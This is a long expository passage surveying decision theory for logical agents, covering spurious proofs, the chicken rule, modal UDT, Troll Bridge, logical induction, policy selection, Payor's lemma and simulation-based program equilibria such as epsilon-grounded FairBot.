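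Occasional random experiments would give the agent real evidence about each action. Demski and Garrabrant object that an action can have different effects when it is a habit than when it is a rare accident. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only in unpredictable random experiments, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may overlook it. The experiments would then suggest that stealing is worthwhile, even though an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

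Copies add another difficulty, which cousin_it raised in reply to a commenter. If the agent and the predictor's copy of it make their random choices independently, the agent learns nothing about the prediction from its own choice. If they share a source of randomness, the problem's author has in effect told the agent where its copy is, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

### Taking any action one proves one won't take

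Nesov proposed a rule to prevent spurious proofs. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". A sound system can then never prove that the agent won't take a given action, because the agent would take it and make the proven statement false.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds an agent around this rule:

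1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from world's code alone that one box yields $1,000,000 and two boxes yield $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one box yields $42. Together with the proof that one box yields $1,000,000, this would imply that the agent doesn't take one box. By the first step, the agent would then take one box, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent finds only the original payoffs and takes one box. By the same argument, it takes the $10.

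The drawback of this approach is that the agent needs an oracle. An earlier version searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but Slepnev objected that this length was a "magic constant" that nothing in the problem determines. Without a limit or an oracle, the agent might find a spurious proof first and stop there.

The second step can also fail. If some action has no provable payoff, Slepnev tells the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A commenter suggested giving such actions a payoff of 0, but Slepnev didn't want to call the resulting choice optimal. He noted that such cases often arise in games between players who differ.

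The chicken rule also makes the agent unpredictable to anyone who reasons in the agent's own proof system. If PA proved that the agent cooperates, it would also prove that the agent doesn't defect, and the agent would then defect. A FairBot that searches in PA therefore never cooperates with the agent.

### The version in modal logic

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), later presented a version without an explicit chicken rule in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The agent collects every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, this outcome occurs" and takes the action with the best outcome among them. As with FairBot and PrudentBot, a formula that puts the agent's reasoning inside □ determines its action.

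*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to describe an agent that uses a halting oracle in modal logic. Let A be "the agent takes the 10" and U be "the agent gets $10". The agent takes the 10 exactly when it proves that doing so yields $10, so A ↔ □(A → U). The world pays $10 exactly when the agent takes the 10, so U ↔ A. Substituting A for U gives A ↔ □(A → A). A → A is a logical truth, so it has a proof and the agent takes the 10. A program with this behavior would still need an oracle, but a person can work out what it does without one because the modal logic GL is decidable.

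The chicken rule still applies in effect. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent then takes an action that it has proved leads to the best outcome, and by soundness it gets that outcome. Fallenstein pointed out in the comments that spurious proofs can therefore still exist, but only when the agent gets the best possible outcome anyway. For example, an agent that takes the $10 may also prove that taking the $5 would have gotten it $10. Another reader observed that only the "malignant" spurious proofs needed eliminating.

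A decision problem is *fair* if PA proves that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chose. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* describes an earlier theorem that for every fair problem, one can add an axiom to PA so that this version of the agent does as well as any agent could.

If the agent's proof system includes a true table of which action leads to which outcome, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to something better, because it would then take that action and, since the proof system is sound, get an outcome better than the best achievable one, which is impossible. The post proves the stronger theorem that the agent does at least as well as any rival decision theory that modal logic can express, provided that the agent's proof system can prove what the rival would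 do and what the rival would get.

No single proof system is enough for every fair problem. For any particular agent of this kind, someone can design a problem that computes that agent's action, then gives the best outcome to every agent that acts differently and the second-best to every agent that acts the same. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the action, but the original agent can't get the best outcome because it can't act differently from itself. The same agent with a stronger proof system can get it, although someone can then design a new problem for the stronger agent.

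The guarantee doesn't cover FairBot because FairBot's move depends on what it can prove about its opponent, as well as on what the opponent does. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against FairBot. An agent that cooperates only after all its proof searches fail may take the same action and get −1.

A more radical repair would remove Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. Removing the theorem would block the spurious proof about the $5 bill, but it would also block the usual proof that two FairBots cooperate, which relies on the same theorem.

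### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents the hardest known case for these repairs and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the simplest version means that PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

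Suppose that the agent crosses if it proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise wades. Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing yields 10. Crossing can't yield both 10 and −10, so the two proofs together prove that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA can also check the proof that led the agent to cross, and so proves that it does cross.
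4. PA has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent wades through the stream. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode, and to its reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice itself, since an agent that needs proof of safety can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on PA's consistency.

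The agent's behavior is harder to excuse in a second version of the problem. Here the agent assigns probabilities to statements, giving probability 0 to anything it can disprove, and maximizes its expected payoff. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. One might expect the agent to cross, since the risk seems small and the gain large.

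The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Suppose it can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose it crosses anyway. It expects a higher payoff from wading, so only the chicken rule could have made it cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10 without the first supposition, and it stays off the bridge. The argument still works if the agent would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion, because it treats the explosion as certain.

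Practice doesn't help either. If the agent sometimes crosses at random, the troll can count that as a dumb reason too. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time, might cross safely for a long while, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. This argument doesn't affect a simpler agent that learns by trial and error and does no logical reasoning. If that agent starts out optimistic, it keeps crossing.

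One objection is that the result depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski replies that the troll can adjust its rule to suit the agent, and that it would be worrying if sensible behavior depended on an arbitrary default. Another commenter defended the agent's reasoning, arguing that if it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was safe and hence that PA was consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do.

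Demski compared the mistake he had in mind to that of a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger, but rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would spoil the follow-up. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that an agent that requires proof might be reasoning sensibly, but not the agent that weighs probabilities, which has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish. That seems right, since this agent's only ground for certainty is an argument that works because the agent will accept it.

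The result puts designers in what Demski calls a catch-22. They need something like the chicken rule to block ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common, but the chicken rule also makes this argument possible.

The agent also can't simply prefer short proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's halting oracle post suggested treating a conditional as silly if the easiest way to prove it is to show that its "if" part is false. Slepnev answered that he could make the test give the wrong result by altering the proof system to lengthen chosen proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a related conjecture of Garrabrant's, using an early form of Troll Bridge that has no troll. One action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the alternative yields 5.

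### Whether "if" means "what would happen if"

These difficulties raise the question of whether a proven conditional correctly expresses "what would happen if I did this". Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the doubt by using their procedure to advise a different program. The program's options are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. PA proves that it doesn't return Med, so PA also proves "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

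An agent that applies the procedure to itself avoids this error, because it takes the recommended action and so would refute any proof that it won't take it. Soares and Fallenstein are uneasy about relying on "self-referential trickery". They also wonder what it means to ask what would happen if a program that always returns Low "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

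An alternative to using proofs is to use a graph. In an ordinary causal graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, each player's action is a separate node, so changing one doesn't change the other. The new graph adds a node for the algorithm that both players run, with arrows to the two actions. To evaluate cooperation, the agent sets the algorithm's output to "cooperate" and follows the arrows. Both actions change, and the agent doesn't have to derive anything from a contradiction.

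The first obstacle is drawing the graph. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in a description of the physical world, even if the other player's version is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough, because if an opponent matches the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the graph needs one arrow to the opponent's move from the algorithm and another from a source of chance.

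The second obstacle is deciding what else changes when the algorithm's output changes. A program that refers to the agent's algorithm clearly depends on it. It is less clear what should happen to a program that tends to agree with the algorithm without referring to it, or to an opponent that relies on a rough model of the agent. Proof search has the advantage here because it derives these connections from the assumption that the agent returns C. The graph would avoid spurious proofs only if someone supplied the connections first.

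People seem able to reason about impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of asking how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. The question would still make sense if someone had proved that P and NP differ, even though any answer would then follow in formal logic. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, for relying on such suppositions before anyone has explained how to evaluate them. He also questions whether a theory of this kind needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood.

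Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the right answer to a choice between $5 and $10 looks obvious only from outside. Someone describing the choice has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can imagine putting a different agent in its place. The agent has to find that boundary from within. They don't think calling such suppositions subjective removes the puzzle, because people take the $10 without difficulty and must be doing something right.

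In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski goes further in defense of conditionals. He argues that if what an agent thinks would happen if it took an action differs from what it expects on learning that it takes the action, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. If so, evidential decision theory is right about "what would happen if". But evidential agents also refuse to cross the troll's bridge, a problem Demski calls "real and concerning".

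## What agents can do before a proof is found

An agent that compares its options can do worse by proving too much before it chooses. Once it has proved what the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma will do, it defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff against either move. An opponent that foresees this will defect too, and both get 0. FairBot avoids this because it follows a fixed rule instead of comparing its options. An agent that does compare them has a reason to cooperate only while, as far as it knows, the other player's move still depends on its own.

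### An agent that can predict its predictor

The best-known example is a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher described and Slepnev formalized. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's code and learn whether the opaque box holds $1,000,000. Whatever it learns, taking the second box adds $1,000. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can work out that this reasoning always ends with the agent taking both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

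*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two precisely specified cases. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. The agent follows proof-based updateless decision theory, so it looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000 before it tries lower payoffs. One of them searches all proofs in PA, and the other searches proofs in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, up to some large length N. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound.

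| Predictor's search | Agent's search | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, any length | ZFC, up to length N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC, up to length N | PA, any length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

When the predictor has the unlimited search, the agent can't run that search to the end, but it can reason about it. The agent always halts, so PA can trace its calculation step by step. If the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does, and the predictor finds the proof and fills the box. ZFC can prove this briefly, so the agent proves "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". It finds no proof of a higher payoff, because it would act on such a proof and ZFC would have proved something false.

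When the agent has the unlimited search, PA can trace the predictor's calculation instead. If the opaque box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and proves no higher payoff for any action. The agent takes both boxes in either case. This argument takes only a few lines in ZFC, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes, and it leaves the opaque box empty.

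One could defend the losing agent on the grounds that it has no proof that the predictor is reliable, since it reasons in PA, which can't prove that the predictor's stronger system is consistent. A commenter on the post accepts this but still finds the result worrying. Because the agent doesn't take one box, "if I take one box, I get nothing" and "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" are both true, but PA proves only the discouraging one.

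The same thing can happen between two players. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. If it treats the human's number as settled, its best reply is 10 minus that number. A human who knows the agent reasons this way can write 9, and the agent will write 1.

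### Choosing before knowing

Updateless decision theory avoids the trap by choosing a policy before considering what the agent has learned. Wei Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, applies it to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent a prize only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. If the prize is $10,000, a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, and refusing earns nothing. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, because paying at that point gains it nothing, so it never gets the prize on tails.

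In the agent simulates predictor problem, the corresponding policy is to take one box regardless of what the agent later works out about the prediction. Even a weak predictor can tell that an agent with this policy will take one box, so it fills the box.

Here, however, the agent has to ignore a result of its own reasoning. Ignoring a coin toss is straightforward, because the agent can go back to the probability of one half it had before looking. If the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead, an agent that has calculated the digit needs to go back to what it believed before the calculation. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for that earlier uncertainty, because it treats every fact of arithmetic as certain from the start.

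The agent can't ignore all its reasoning either. It has to study the predictor's code to learn that the predictor rewards taking one box. Someone therefore has to decide how much reasoning the agent does before it chooses a policy and how much it does after.

For agents that rely on proofs, there may be no suitable point at which to stop reasoning. A comment on Demski's 2017 post *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that searches in PA+1 for a limited time and an agent that reasons in PA for much longer. If the agent stopped well before the predictor's time limit, it could argue that a short proof of its one-boxing would exist and that the predictor would find it. The agent would then take one box and get $1,000,000, without knowing whether PA+1 is sound.

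But an agent that always stops early will do badly in problems that reward longer thought, so it would have to recognize when to stop. By the time it does, it must have reasoned little enough that the predictor can still prove what it does, but enough to verify that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in the time available to it. Without that verification, the agent can't rule out getting the money from both boxes. According to the comment, the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any length of proof meets both conditions. An agent that could trust the predictor without a proof wouldn't have to meet the second.

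### Prices for sentences without a proof

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner has not worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know the input but not have worked out the output, for example because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. They have to look to learn how the coin landed, but they can work out whether the digit is even by thinking.

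The usual laws of probability don't allow the second kind of doubt. If A implies B, they require B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace these laws with a single requirement, which they describe using a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Each day, a slow deductive process proves more theorems. Traders are programs that compute what to buy and sell from the prices, and they must be efficient, meaning that they produce their orders in polynomial time.

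A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the theorems proved so far leave open. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

The traders are a test of the prices and need not exist as separate parties, but Garrabrant and colleagues use them to build an algorithm that meets the requirement. For any one trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm merges a growing list of traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this large trader would not trade.

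Many of the properties one would want in a careful reasoner follow from this. Suppose an efficient program lists one sentence a day, and all of them turn out to be true. If the market kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could buy every one and double its money each time. The prices must therefore approach $1, even if the market has far too little time to prove each sentence. If the pattern of true and false sentences looks random, the prices approach the fraction that are true. For example, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" ends up at about 10 cents for large n, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits.

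The price of each sentence also converges, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) sketches why. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 20 cents a share each time. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

On any given day, though, the requirement guarantees almost nothing. A logical inductor would still be one if the prices on its first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in that time. There is also no general way to calculate how long a price will take to get close to its final value. If there were, a program could wait until each price was within 10 cents of its final value. Every provable sentence would then be at 90 cents or more and every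 disprovable one at 10 cents or less, so the program could always tell the two apart, which logicians have shown to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Levine proposes logical induction as a way for an agent to estimate how an unfamiliar program is likely to behave before any proof is available. The agent can act on the probability it assigns at each step to "my opponent cooperates", whereas DUPOC can act only on whether it has found a proof. The agent can expect these probabilities to be accurate after a long series of similar matches, but the theory doesn't guarantee accuracy in its first match.

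### Acting on the prices

The simplest way to use the prices is to estimate the payoff of each action if the agent takes it, then take the action with the highest estimate. This is evidential decision theory with market prices as the probabilities. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this method can fail even when the agent is only choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

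The failure depends on conditional bets, which lapse if their condition turns out to be false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets all of it that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The other traders can't afford to move the market's estimates much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were correct and its bets about the $10 lapse, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A spurious proof causes much the same failure.

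One reader suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't make the dominant trader lose anything. The agent must sometimes take the 10 for that trader to lose, and it isn't enough for the market to expect that it might.

The agent can do this by exploring. On a small fraction of days, which it picks by a rule the market can't predict, it takes each action regardless of the estimates. The trader's bets about the 10 are then settled, and the trader loses its money. Garrabrant reports that the agent comes to take the 10 on all but the exploration days. A drawback is that some actions are disastrous even if the agent takes them rarely.

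Exploration also cuts the link between an agent's action and other agents' predictions. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict and copy its moves, and both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee when the agent will explore, so when the agent defects as an experiment, the opponent still cooperates. The agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns that defecting scores higher. As it defects more often, the opponent predicts this and defects too. The agent still finds in its experiments that its move doesn't affect the opponent's, so it keeps defecting and both end up with 0.

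Garrabrant's second example is close to Newcomb's problem. The agent again chooses between the 5 and the 10, but it also gets a bonus of, say, $100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the 5. The predictor uses the same market prices as the agent. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get about $105. But on any given day the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes while exploring, so the agent learns that the 10 is worth $5 more. It settles on the 10 and gets little more than $10.

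FairBot's opponents don't face this problem, because a program can't defect if there is a proof that it cooperates. Prices don't give the same guarantee, because a prediction can be right on average but wrong on the days from which the agent learns.

In the discussion of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, cousin_it noted that agents with a halting oracle can choose the 10 without an explicit rule for exploring, so the difficulty might lie in the approximation rather than the ideal it approximates. Eisenstat agreed about the two bills, saying that the market would get them right if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and respected simple logical relations between sentences. He added that the interesting problems are those where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to, and that these would probably need new ideas.

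The second obstacle Garrabrant describes remains even if the predictor can foresee every experiment. A very powerful predictor knows everything relevant except one bit, which the agent knows. The agent gets a large bonus if the bit is 1 and the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. But the agent takes the 10 either way and never gets the bonus, because when the bit is 0 there is no bonus to win, and when it is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit were 0.

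Garrabrant thinks this situation is common, and compares it to poker and to keeping secrets. If people refuse to answer a question only when they have something to hide, their refusal reveals that they are hiding something, so it can help to refuse even when there is nothing to hide. An agent that doesn't know the bit yet would want to commit itself to the better policy, so it would prefer to replace its own way of deciding with a different one. Updateless decision theory would solve the problem if the agent could return to its original beliefs, but a logical inductor has no fixed set of original beliefs that it revises as it learns, and its prices on an early day are just worse estimates.

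### Letting early prices choose the policy

Demski proposed using those early prices anyway. In *Predictable Exploration* and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, both from 2017, the agent decides in two stages. It runs the market for a short time and uses the prices to choose a policy, a program that takes later prices as input and returns an action. It then runs the market for much longer and takes the action the policy returns. The agent still explores, but it does so early, when choosing a policy, so that others with more computing time can predict which policy it will try.

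This solves the agent-simulates-predictor problem if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work out the choice. The early market's probabilities don't settle what the predictor will do, but they can come to reflect the correlation between one-boxing policies and full boxes. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can even take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

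An agent using this method also pays in the counterfactual mugging, as long as the digit of pi is too hard for the early market to calculate. The agent refuses to pay the predictor who writes about a possible scandal. A policy of paying changes when the letters arrive but not how often scandals happen, so by the early market's estimates, paying only loses money.

It is less clear which policy works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski's candidate is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If two NicerBots estimate each other's probabilities correctly, neither can settle at a probability below 1, because each always goes a little higher than the other.

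NicerBot is not quite an equilibrium. If its opponent cooperates with probability p, NicerBot cooperates with probability p + 0.01, up to a maximum of 1. With the payoffs used so far, the opponent earns three times NicerBot's probability minus its own, or 2p + 0.03 until NicerBot reaches the maximum. This rises with p, so the opponent does best by cooperating with probability 99%. Above that, NicerBot already cooperates with certainty, so cooperating more only lowers the opponent's payoff. At 99%, the opponent gets 2.01 and NicerBot 1.97, both close to the 2 that each would get if both always cooperated.

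A more serious difficulty is that the exploring agents Garrabrant describes defect against NicerBot, because they learn from their experiments that the other player's estimate doesn't respond to what they do. Another is that the agent learns from how others treat each policy, which gives them a reason to influence what it learns. A shrewd opponent might defect on purpose until the agent learned to adopt a policy that cooperates much more than the opponent does.

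Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because nothing in it determines how long the first stage should be. If the stage is too long, the prices already reflect what the agent needed to ignore. If it is too short, the prices are still close to arbitrary and the agent commits to a foolish policy. If the first stage grows more slowly, the method handles more problems, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies in all of them. An earlier stage could choose the length, but then its own length would have to be chosen. Demski is also fairly sure that the method fails on the troll's bridge. The first stage has to keep growing if the agent is to improve, so it eventually becomes long enough for the agent to find the argument against crossing.

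The early market can compare policies much as an outsider compares different agents in the same situation, because it is still uncertain which policy the agent will follow. The agent loses this ability later. Demski concludes that there may be no single right answer to "what would happen if I did this", only a series of answers from reasoners who have thought for different lengths of time.

Two agents also have to coordinate their choices. In the discussion of *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post from March 2026, one participant argues that choosing a policy in advance makes good use of existing coordination, such as that between an agent's own past and future decisions, but doesn't create coordination between agents that had not been considering each other. The participant suggests that creating it requires each agent to start taking account of some shared calculation, such as a contract,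 and that this is a form of learning an updateless agent tries to avoid. The suggestion is only a sketch, but the conflict is real, because an agent has to learn enough about its partner to have something to respond to, and each thing it learns may leave it worse off.

### When high probability replaces proof

Agents that have to act before they find proofs would be helped if the argument that two FairBots cooperate also worked for beliefs. Let B(x) mean "the agent gives x a probability above 0.9", and suppose that two copies of a program each cooperate if they believe, in this sense, that the other will.

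When such copies rely on proofs, Löb's theorem guarantees that they cooperate. The theorem's proof fails for B because beliefs don't obey distribution, the rule for combining two proofs into a third. If x and "x implies y" each have a probability of 0.91, the probability of y may be as low as 0.82, which is below the threshold. Each further step of this kind can lower the probability more.

The theorem itself is also false for beliefs, as Demski explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. If it held, an agent confident that its belief about x is reliable would have to believe x. But people are often confident that their opinion on a question is accurate when their opinion is that the answer is no. The theorem's failure has the advantage that an agent can trust its own judgment without having to believe everything it might come to believe, but it also removes the step that made cooperation certain.

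Without that step, the two copies can either both be sure of cooperation and cooperate, or both be sure of defection and defect. Their beliefs are correct in both cases. FairBot's code also left both outcomes possible, but Löb's theorem ruled out mutual defection. Here the outcome depends on the agents' starting beliefs. NicerBot's small extra chance of cooperating is one way to push them toward mutual cooperation, but it is written into the program and doesn't follow from logic.

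Payor's lemma, which derives x from □(□x → x) → x, holds up better. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski replaces □ with B and assumes two rules:

- If the system proves a, it proves that a has probability 1.
- If the system proves a → b, it proves that b is at least as probable as a.

The second rule supplies the weak form of distribution that the lemma needs. Since x logically implies "B(x) → x", "B(x) → x" is at least as probable as x. So if the probability of x is above 0.9, the probability of "B(x) → x" is too.

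The agents act on beliefs, but the lemma still requires a proof of how they respond to those beliefs, and it yields a proof that they cooperate. It shows that agents whose rules refer to probabilities can cooperate for reasons a proof system can verify, but it doesn't cover agents that are only fairly sure how the others' code works.

Demski's two rules may also be too weak to describe real probabilities. They are consistent, but one way to satisfy them is to give every sentence probability 1, including contradictions. Demski would like to add two more rules, that disproved sentences have probability 0 and that the probabilities of a and b have the same sum as the probabilities of "a and b" and "a or b". Whether all four rules are consistent together is unknown. Sentences that refer to their own probability, such as "this sentence has a probability below one half", could make them inconsistent.

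Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to prove Payor's lemma in a system that Christiano and others had already shown to be consistent. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Kumar applied the lemma to three agents with different standards of evidence. If they require probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each asks whether the group would cooperate if its members were at least 0.9 sure that it would, and the lemma then implies that all three cooperate.

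Demski objected that the proof relies on a false assumption, that a sentence has probability 1 only if the system proves it. Consider the sentence L, "L has a probability below 1". If L had a probability below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact. But that fact is L itself, so L must have probability 1. This makes L false, so a sound system can't prove it. Kumar needs the assumption to get from "x is provable" to "it is provable that x is probable", the first of Demski's two rules, so the argument doesn't show that the rules hold in Christiano's system. In October 2024 Kumar added a note to the post, calling its framing somewhat confused and asking readers not to take it literally, but standing by some of the intuitions.

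A commenter on Kumar's post considered agents that cooperate only with some probability when their condition is met. If each of three agents cooperates with a probability of at least 0.9, all three cooperate with a probability of at least 0.7, since each agent lowers the joint probability by at most 0.1. At two thirds each, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Demski pointed out that the system then proves only that it assigns cooperation a certain probability, not that the group cooperates. This proof is good evidence of cooperation only if the system's probabilities are good.

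In November 2025, Demski looked for a general method of choosing actions that would use Payor's lemma as proof-based agents use Löb's theorem. The rule for Critch's group assumes that everyone already knows what "cooperate" means, but a general method would have to find the outcome worth aiming for. For provability, Demski could write down a candidate by analogy. It resembles the method based on Löb's theorem, but the resemblance depends on that theorem and so disappears for probabilities, where he had no procedure to suggest. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a reference entry last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility, and *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, also from spring 2026, uses only the logic of proofs.

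Other recent work studies mutual prediction without using either theorem. When two agents predict each other, each needs hypotheses that include reasoners like itself, which ordinary prediction methods usually exclude as too complex. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that there are predictors whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. The construction relies on an oracle that answers questions about the predictor's own output. These agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but with such beliefs they could either cooperate or both defect.

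## Simulation as the other way to predict an agent

A program that has its opponent's source code can also predict the opponent by running it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious design is a program that runs the opponent against itself and copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot without proving anything. It also works when the players submit their programs in turn, because if the first player submits this program, the second does best to submit one that cooperates with it.

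If both players submit a program that simulates its opponent, neither program ever outputs a move. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so no run ever finishes. When two FairBots play, each one's move also depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem gives a finite proof that both cooperate. That proof doesn't require tracing one program's search into the other's, as a step-by-step simulation would.

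### Cooperating outright once in a while

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) repaired the program by adding one line. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its move. Later papers call this program ε-grounded FairBot.

Suppose both players submit it with ε = 0.01. The first program has a 1% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the second program, which has a 1% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs the first again. The chance that the chain reaches n nested calls is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of nested calls is (1 − ε)/ε, or 0.99/0.01 = 99. Half of all chains end within about 70 calls, but about one in a hundred goes past 450.

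The innermost program cooperates outright, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on up to the program playing the match. Both players therefore cooperate every time, even though each program has only a 1% chance of cooperating outright.

This is also an equilibrium. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent's expected payoff is then 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p, which simplifies to 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p. This rises with p as long as ε is below two thirds, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. When ε is 0.01, the opponent gets 2 by always cooperating and 0.03 by always defecting.

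Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot once in a hundred matches, so it loses 0.01 per match on average. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of calls. At ε = 0.001, the average loss falls to 0.001 and the average chain length rises to 999 calls.

Oesterheld compares ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost run of the program corresponds to the first round, and each run around it corresponds to the next round. The same construction turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs, which inherit the strategies' properties. For example, tit for tat loses only the first round to an opponent that always defects, and ε-grounded FairBot similarly loses only a little to DefectBot.

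The construction works only for strategies that react to the opponent's last move alone. It can't reproduce "grim trigger", which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, because that strategy depends on the whole history. To use more of the history, a program would have to start several simulations in each run, and then the runs might never end.

### More players and shared random numbers

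The same problem arises with three players if each program simulates both of the others. At ε = 0.01, each run starts 1.98 new runs on average, so new runs start faster than old ones end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calculates that the chance of ever halting is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1%.

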